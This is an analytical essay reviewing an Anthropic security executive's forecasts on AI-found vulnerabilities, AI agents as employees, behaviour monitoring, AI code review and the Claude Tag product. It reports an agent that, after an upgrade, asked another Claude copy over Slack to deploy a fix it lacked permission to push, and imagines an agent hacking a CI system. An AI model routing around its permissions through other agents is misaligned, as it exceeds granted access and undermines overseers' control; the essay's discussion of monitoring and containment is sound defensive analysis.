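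In June 2026, Clinton looked further ahead, predicting in a keynote abstract on confidential computing that newly shipped software will stop having security bugs in two to five years (Clinton, 2026). Companies already run automated tests on new code before releasing it. Clinton expects all of them to add a model as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, and to fix whatever it finds. He calls the result a "permanent defender advantage". It depends on nobody stealing the model's weights and on customers having reliable access, since they would otherwise turn to open models.

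Microsoft's figures for 2026 are encouraging, although those fixes were for software already in use. The condition about theft is harder to follow. If a company had already checked its code with a Mythos-class model, a thief running the same model would presumably find little that the company had missed. A leak would do the most harm earlier, while much of the world's software was still unchecked.

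Attackers also don't always need a flaw in the code. The Colonial attackers used a leaked password, many of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen credentials, and the North Korean workers applied for jobs.

The timing is a bigger difficulty. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Clinton estimated in the keynote that open models were only 7 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, and that he urged companies to harden their systems before the gap closed. By his numbers, anyone could download a model with Mythos's skills by about April 2027, even if nobody stole Anthropic's weights, but the lasting advantage would not arrive before the middle of 2028. Attackers would therefore have such a model for at least 14 months, and possibly more than four years, while the bugs remained in much of the world's software.

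## AI agents as employees: the 2025 Axios interview and Las Vegas talk

In April 2025, Clinton warned in Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* that companies would soon issue accounts to AI agents as well as people. He developed the forecast that September at a summit for technology executives in Las Vegas. Companies trust whoever is using an account they have issued, which is why stolen passwords and fraudulent job applications work.

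### The Axios forecast

Clinton told Axios that virtual employees would start to appear on company networks within a year. The agents of early 2025 mostly did one programmed job, such as responding to reports of phishing emails. Virtual employees, with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords, would have far more autonomy.

He said companies still had to work out how to secure such an agent's accounts, how much of the network it should reach, and who was responsible for what it did. He gave the example of an agent that hacks the company's continuous integration system while trying to finish a task. That system merges and tests new code before release, so anyone who controls it could slip changes into the company's products. A person who hacked the system would face punishment, but Clinton asked who should answer for an agent that did so after running for a couple of weeks.

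Clinton wanted tools that show what an agent's account is doing, and a new way to classify accounts. Companies usually separate people's accounts from programs' accounts, and an agent fits neither category well because it is software that decides for itself how to do a job. Axios noted that Okta, which sells login systems, had already released a product for monitoring "non-human" accounts that February.

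Clinton said Anthropic was responsible for testing whether its models could withstand attacks and for limiting their misuse. Those duties do not determine who is responsible for an agent inside a customer's company.

### Planning for better models

The forecast followed from advice that Clinton had been giving since at least the autumn of 2024. He spoke at Sierra Ventures' summit that year, probably on 17 October, judging by the file names of the photographs in *SIERRA Ventures' 19th Annual CXO Summit* (Gherini, 2024). He warned that an AI project started then would be outdated by the time it was ready. He called being on an exponential curve "a very difficult thing to internalize" when planning products and strategy. Sierra Ventures concluded that companies should build systems flexible enough to take a new model, and should not tune them too closely to the current one. That seems sensible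 even if models improve more slowly than Clinton expected.

In June 2025 he gave a keynote on the same theme at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco and joined a panel on moving confidential AI from pilot projects into regular use. The summit's published abstract for the keynote refers to "4x effective compute", a measure that normally includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more hardware. But the abstract opens with a claim about compute alone, that it has grown about fourfold a year for 70 years.

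Clinton repeated that claim in Las Vegas, where it implied growth of 4^68, or about 10^41, between 1957 and 2025. Measured growth is far lower. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that training computation doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning, the approach behind today's models, took over around 2010. That is growth of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. Since 2010 the rate has been 4.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Putting 53 years at the old rate together with 15 at the new one gives:

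total growth = (1.33 to 1.63)^53 × 4.4^15 ≈ 10^16 to 10^21

Over the whole period, that works out to about 1.7 to 2.0 times a year. Clinton's rate gives a total at least 10^20 times too high.

Citing a 70-year trend makes Clinton's forecasts sound safer than they are, because a trend that had lasted through several slumps in AI research would seem very likely to continue. The boom is much younger than that, and Epoch AI attributes most of it to increased spending, which companies can't keep multiplying forever. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year.

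In Las Vegas, Clinton predicted only that the recent pace would continue for at least two years, until September 2027. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put growth at five times a year for frontier language models, but this is an average since 2020, so a recent change would be slow to show up in it.

### The argument in Las Vegas

Clinton began by saying that he wanted to "AGI-pill" the audience. A show of hands followed, the only recorded exchange with an audience from any of these appearances. He defined the phrase as believing that models will get smarter, which is milder than its more common meaning, believing that AI will soon match humans at most work.

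He then asked the audience to imagine a time traveller telling a medieval blacksmith about factories that make more horseshoes in a day than the blacksmith's guild has made in ten years. The blacksmith might worry about jobs, or about the quality of the horseshoes, without guessing that people would eventually stop using horses for transport. Clinton thought people in IT were in the blacksmith's position.

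His security argument started from how ordinary staff get access. New employees have no permissions on their first day and collect more as colleagues come to trust them. Companies usually give a software program a service account instead, which allows only what that program needs. This works well for a simple agent that sorts items into categories, because everyone knows the limits of what it can do.

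But in Clinton's example, a company wants an agent to make a PowerPoint slide. The agent needs a virtual desktop with a web browser to reach Office 365 or Google Workspace. Those services are designed for accounts used by people, so the agent ends up controlling an account much like an employee's, and a narrow service account is no longer enough.

Clinton concluded that companies should handle agents as they handle insider threats. An insider-risk programme assumes that someone may already be past the outer defences and moving towards the most valuable systems. He also thought preventive controls would lag because companies were under pressure to deploy AI quickly, "in some cases with no idea what the right defenses are". Security teams would therefore have to rely more on detection and response, which means noticing misbehaviour and stopping it before it does much damage.

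The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) later reported that speakers agreed defences had lagged, with agents arriving faster than the security models meant to contain them. The consortium promotes one of the proposed remedies, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The second half of the argument is harder to accept. Detection helps when an agent misbehaves gradually, but an agent can delete a database or send out a customer list in seconds, before anyone has read the alert.

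### What Anthropic did with its own agents

Anthropic has relied on prevention more than the Las Vegas talk suggests. In that talk, Clinton said that narrowly scoped accounts no longer made much sense as models got smarter. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026), however, he advised companies to give every agent "a single-purpose identity with the minimum permissions for its job".

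When something breaks, one of Anthropic's agents reads the logs, finds the cause, writes a report and sometimes writes a fix. Its only permissions are to create documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live systems, so it can't deploy the fix.

After a model upgrade, this agent asked another copy of Claude, which could write code, to push the fix. It sent the request over Slack on its own initiative, and a human review step caught it. Clinton says he "had to learn the hard way" that an agent's access includes whatever other agents will do for it. He now advises limiting an agent's access and actions rather than relying on the model's instructions or on beliefs about what it can do.

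This is a mild version of what he had imagined for Axios. It supports his comparison of agents to staff, who also get around restrictions by asking a colleague. But a preventive control stopped it. The two approaches can coexist, and Clinton still calls agents "a new type of insider threat". Anthropic sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to a central security log, and raises alerts when agents misbehave.

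The article also partly answers who is responsible. Human engineers own the final approval of code, so the company can hold someone accountable. But for some lower-risk code, Claude both reviews and merges the change, and people check only a sample of those decisions afterwards. The log can show which agent acted and why, but not which person should be held accountable for the action.

When agents work across several companies, each company also needs a way to tell whose agent it is dealing with. Converge Digest reported that in June 2026 the Linux Foundation was still only proposing an identity system for this, based on internet domain names.

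### Reviving behaviour analytics

To detect misbehaving agents, Clinton wanted to bring back user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which he called a fad from about five years earlier. The software learns what an account normally does, such as when it logs in and which files it opens, and raises an alarm when the account does something unusual. It fell out of favour because it was "way too noisy".

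Suppose, as an invented example, that a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them goes wrong. If the software catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. With that much noise, analysts would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Clinton favoured trying again mainly because he thought it more likely to succeed than prevention, given how quickly companies had to deploy. He also suggested judging an agent's behaviour against what a person had asked it to do. This could be a real improvement because an agent, unlike a human employee, usually has written instructions for what it is doing at a given moment. A monitor can therefore check whether an action such as opening the payroll database makes sense for the task. Clinton offered no evidence that this would reduce false alarms enough.

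Model upgrades are another difficulty because they can change the behaviour of many agents at once. The agent that asked for help on Slack did so after an upgrade, and an alarm for unusual behaviour might well have caught it. But Clinton writes that messages between agents have since become normal at Anthropic. A profile based on the old pattern would now raise alarms constantly.

### Code review by people and models

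Clinton also wanted AI to check code. Security teams regard code review by a second engineer as the best protection against a single rogue employee. Clinton told the Las Vegas audience that Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law on corporate accounts, calls for this kind of review as the main control against financial wrongdoing. The law doesn't mention code review, but companies commonly use code reviews to satisfy their auditors.

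He thought human review was "maybe 25% effective", because reviewers who find a change too complicated often just approve it. If a model could stop 50% of bugs, he argued, using it would be an obvious gain. Both percentages are Clinton's guesses. If 100 bugs reach review, they give these results:

| Who reviews the code | Bugs caught | Bugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 25 | 75 |
| A model | 50 | 50 |
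| Both, if their checks are independent | 62 or 63 | 37 or 38 |
| Both, if the model catches everything the person does | 50 | 50 |

If the checks are independent, the model catches half of the 75 bugs that the person missed, so 100 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 remain. If the person catches only bugs that the model also catches, the person's review adds nothing.

Clinton writes that Anthropic's newer automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Earlier checks had already missed those bugs, so if his guess of 50% were right and the checks were independent, the newer ones should have caught half. But bugs that cause incidents may be harder to spot than most, and catching a third is still a useful gain.

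Anthropic tries to make its checks independent by running several AI reviewers on every change, each with a narrow focus and its own context. Clinton says the reviewers don't share biases and blind spots. That claim is probably too strong if they run on the same model, particularly if that model also wrote the code.

Catching accidental bugs is different from catching a rogue employee, who will try to make a harmful change look innocent. Anthropic's security team therefore tests new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes. Until the team trusts a reviewer, that reviewer can only post comments for a person to approve.

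### Code, junior jobs and buying software

In September 2025 Clinton estimated that Claude was writing 80 to 90% of all code at Anthropic. He thought the share might reach 98% in 18 months, around March 2027. An engineer would then hand over a day's tasks in the morning and check the results in the evening.

His 2026 article gives about 80%, the bottom of the earlier range. The share may not have fallen, because the earlier figure was a spoken estimate and the 2026 figure counts only code that Anthropic merged. But there is no sign yet of a rise towards 98%.

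Clinton says that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If Claude writes 80% of that code, the 20% left to engineers is still 1.6 times the old total. Engineers who now mostly direct agents would be writing more code by hand than before, which seems unlikely. The eightfold and 80% figures probably measure different things.

In Las Vegas, Clinton said that Anthropic's desire to hire junior staff was "sort of waning". He said the company could automate almost everything junior staff did, from IT and compliance to physical security, and that those it already had were using the models to do more senior work. He expected the same change to send shock waves through the economy within 18 to 36 months, though he said this was his own view and "maybe it's not" true. He didn't say how a company that stops hiring junior staff would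 find senior engineers later.

He returned to horses at the end of the talk. Their numbers fell steeply once people had cars, but he said many of those that remain are in some ways "living their best lives". He meant that IT work would move to a higher level of abstraction. The analogy is a strange comfort for anyone worried about their job, because most horses did not move into better roles and the population shrank.

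Clinton also thought companies would buy less software. About a year earlier, a recruiter with an English degree and no coding experience had sent his team a Python script and asked what to do with it. He questioned why a company whose recruiters can write their own tools would pay for an outside product that gives attackers another way in. He made an exception for vendors with unique data, such as sellers of software that detects attacks on laptops and servers, and said he was "not trying to oversell it".

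A homemade tool can also give attackers a way in, especially if its author can't judge whether it is safe. Anthropic has since partly answered the recruiter's question. Clinton says the company steers non-technical teams towards hosting their apps on an internal platform, so that they don't run software the security team doesn't know about.

### The AI teammate

Clinton's most specific forecast in Las Vegas was that startups would begin offering "an AI that joins your team" in roughly eight to nine months. He expected the first versions to be rough. IT Revolution's *Enterprise Tech Leadership Summit Las Vegas* (2025) dates the event to 23–25 September, which puts the predicted launches in late May or June 2026, slightly later than the April 2026 he had implied to Axios.

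Anthropic released a product of this kind, Claude Tag, on 23 June 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, describes a version of Claude that takes requests in Slack, breaks them into stages and works through them independently. It compares with Clinton's description as follows:

| What Clinton described | Claude Tag at launch, as Nolan reports it |
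|---|---|
| A name | Yes: one "Claude" identity shared across the company |
| A Slack account | Yes: it works in public channels as a visible team member |
| Memory | Yes: it learns about the company over time |
| Onboarding like a new employee's | Partly: it picks up context from channels |
| Its own role | Partly: administrators choose its tools and information for each channel |
| An email account | Not mentioned |
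| A virtual desktop | Not mentioned |
| Attending team meetings | Not mentioned |

The timing of Clinton's forecast was very good. Nolan also names a startup, Viktor, among the companies that had already released similar tools, so startups were offering them by the date Clinton gave. As an Anthropic executive, Clinton may have known something about the company's plans, which would make the forecast less impressive. The products were less like employees than he had suggested, at least in the case of Claude Tag, which Anthropic released as a beta for its business customers.

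Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag was landing 65% of that team's product engineering changes. Clinton puts the share of merged code from Claude Tag's internal version at more than half across Anthropic.

Claude Tag's design also limits the slow build-up of permissions that worried Clinton. Administrators decide which tools and memories Claude can use in each channel, so a company can still grant too much access, but only by choosing to. A Claude working with the HR team doesn't pass information to the engineers.

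Clinton expected virtual coworkers to change the wider economy 18 to 36 months after the talk, the same period he gave for the effects on junior jobs. That period runs from March 2027 to September 2028.
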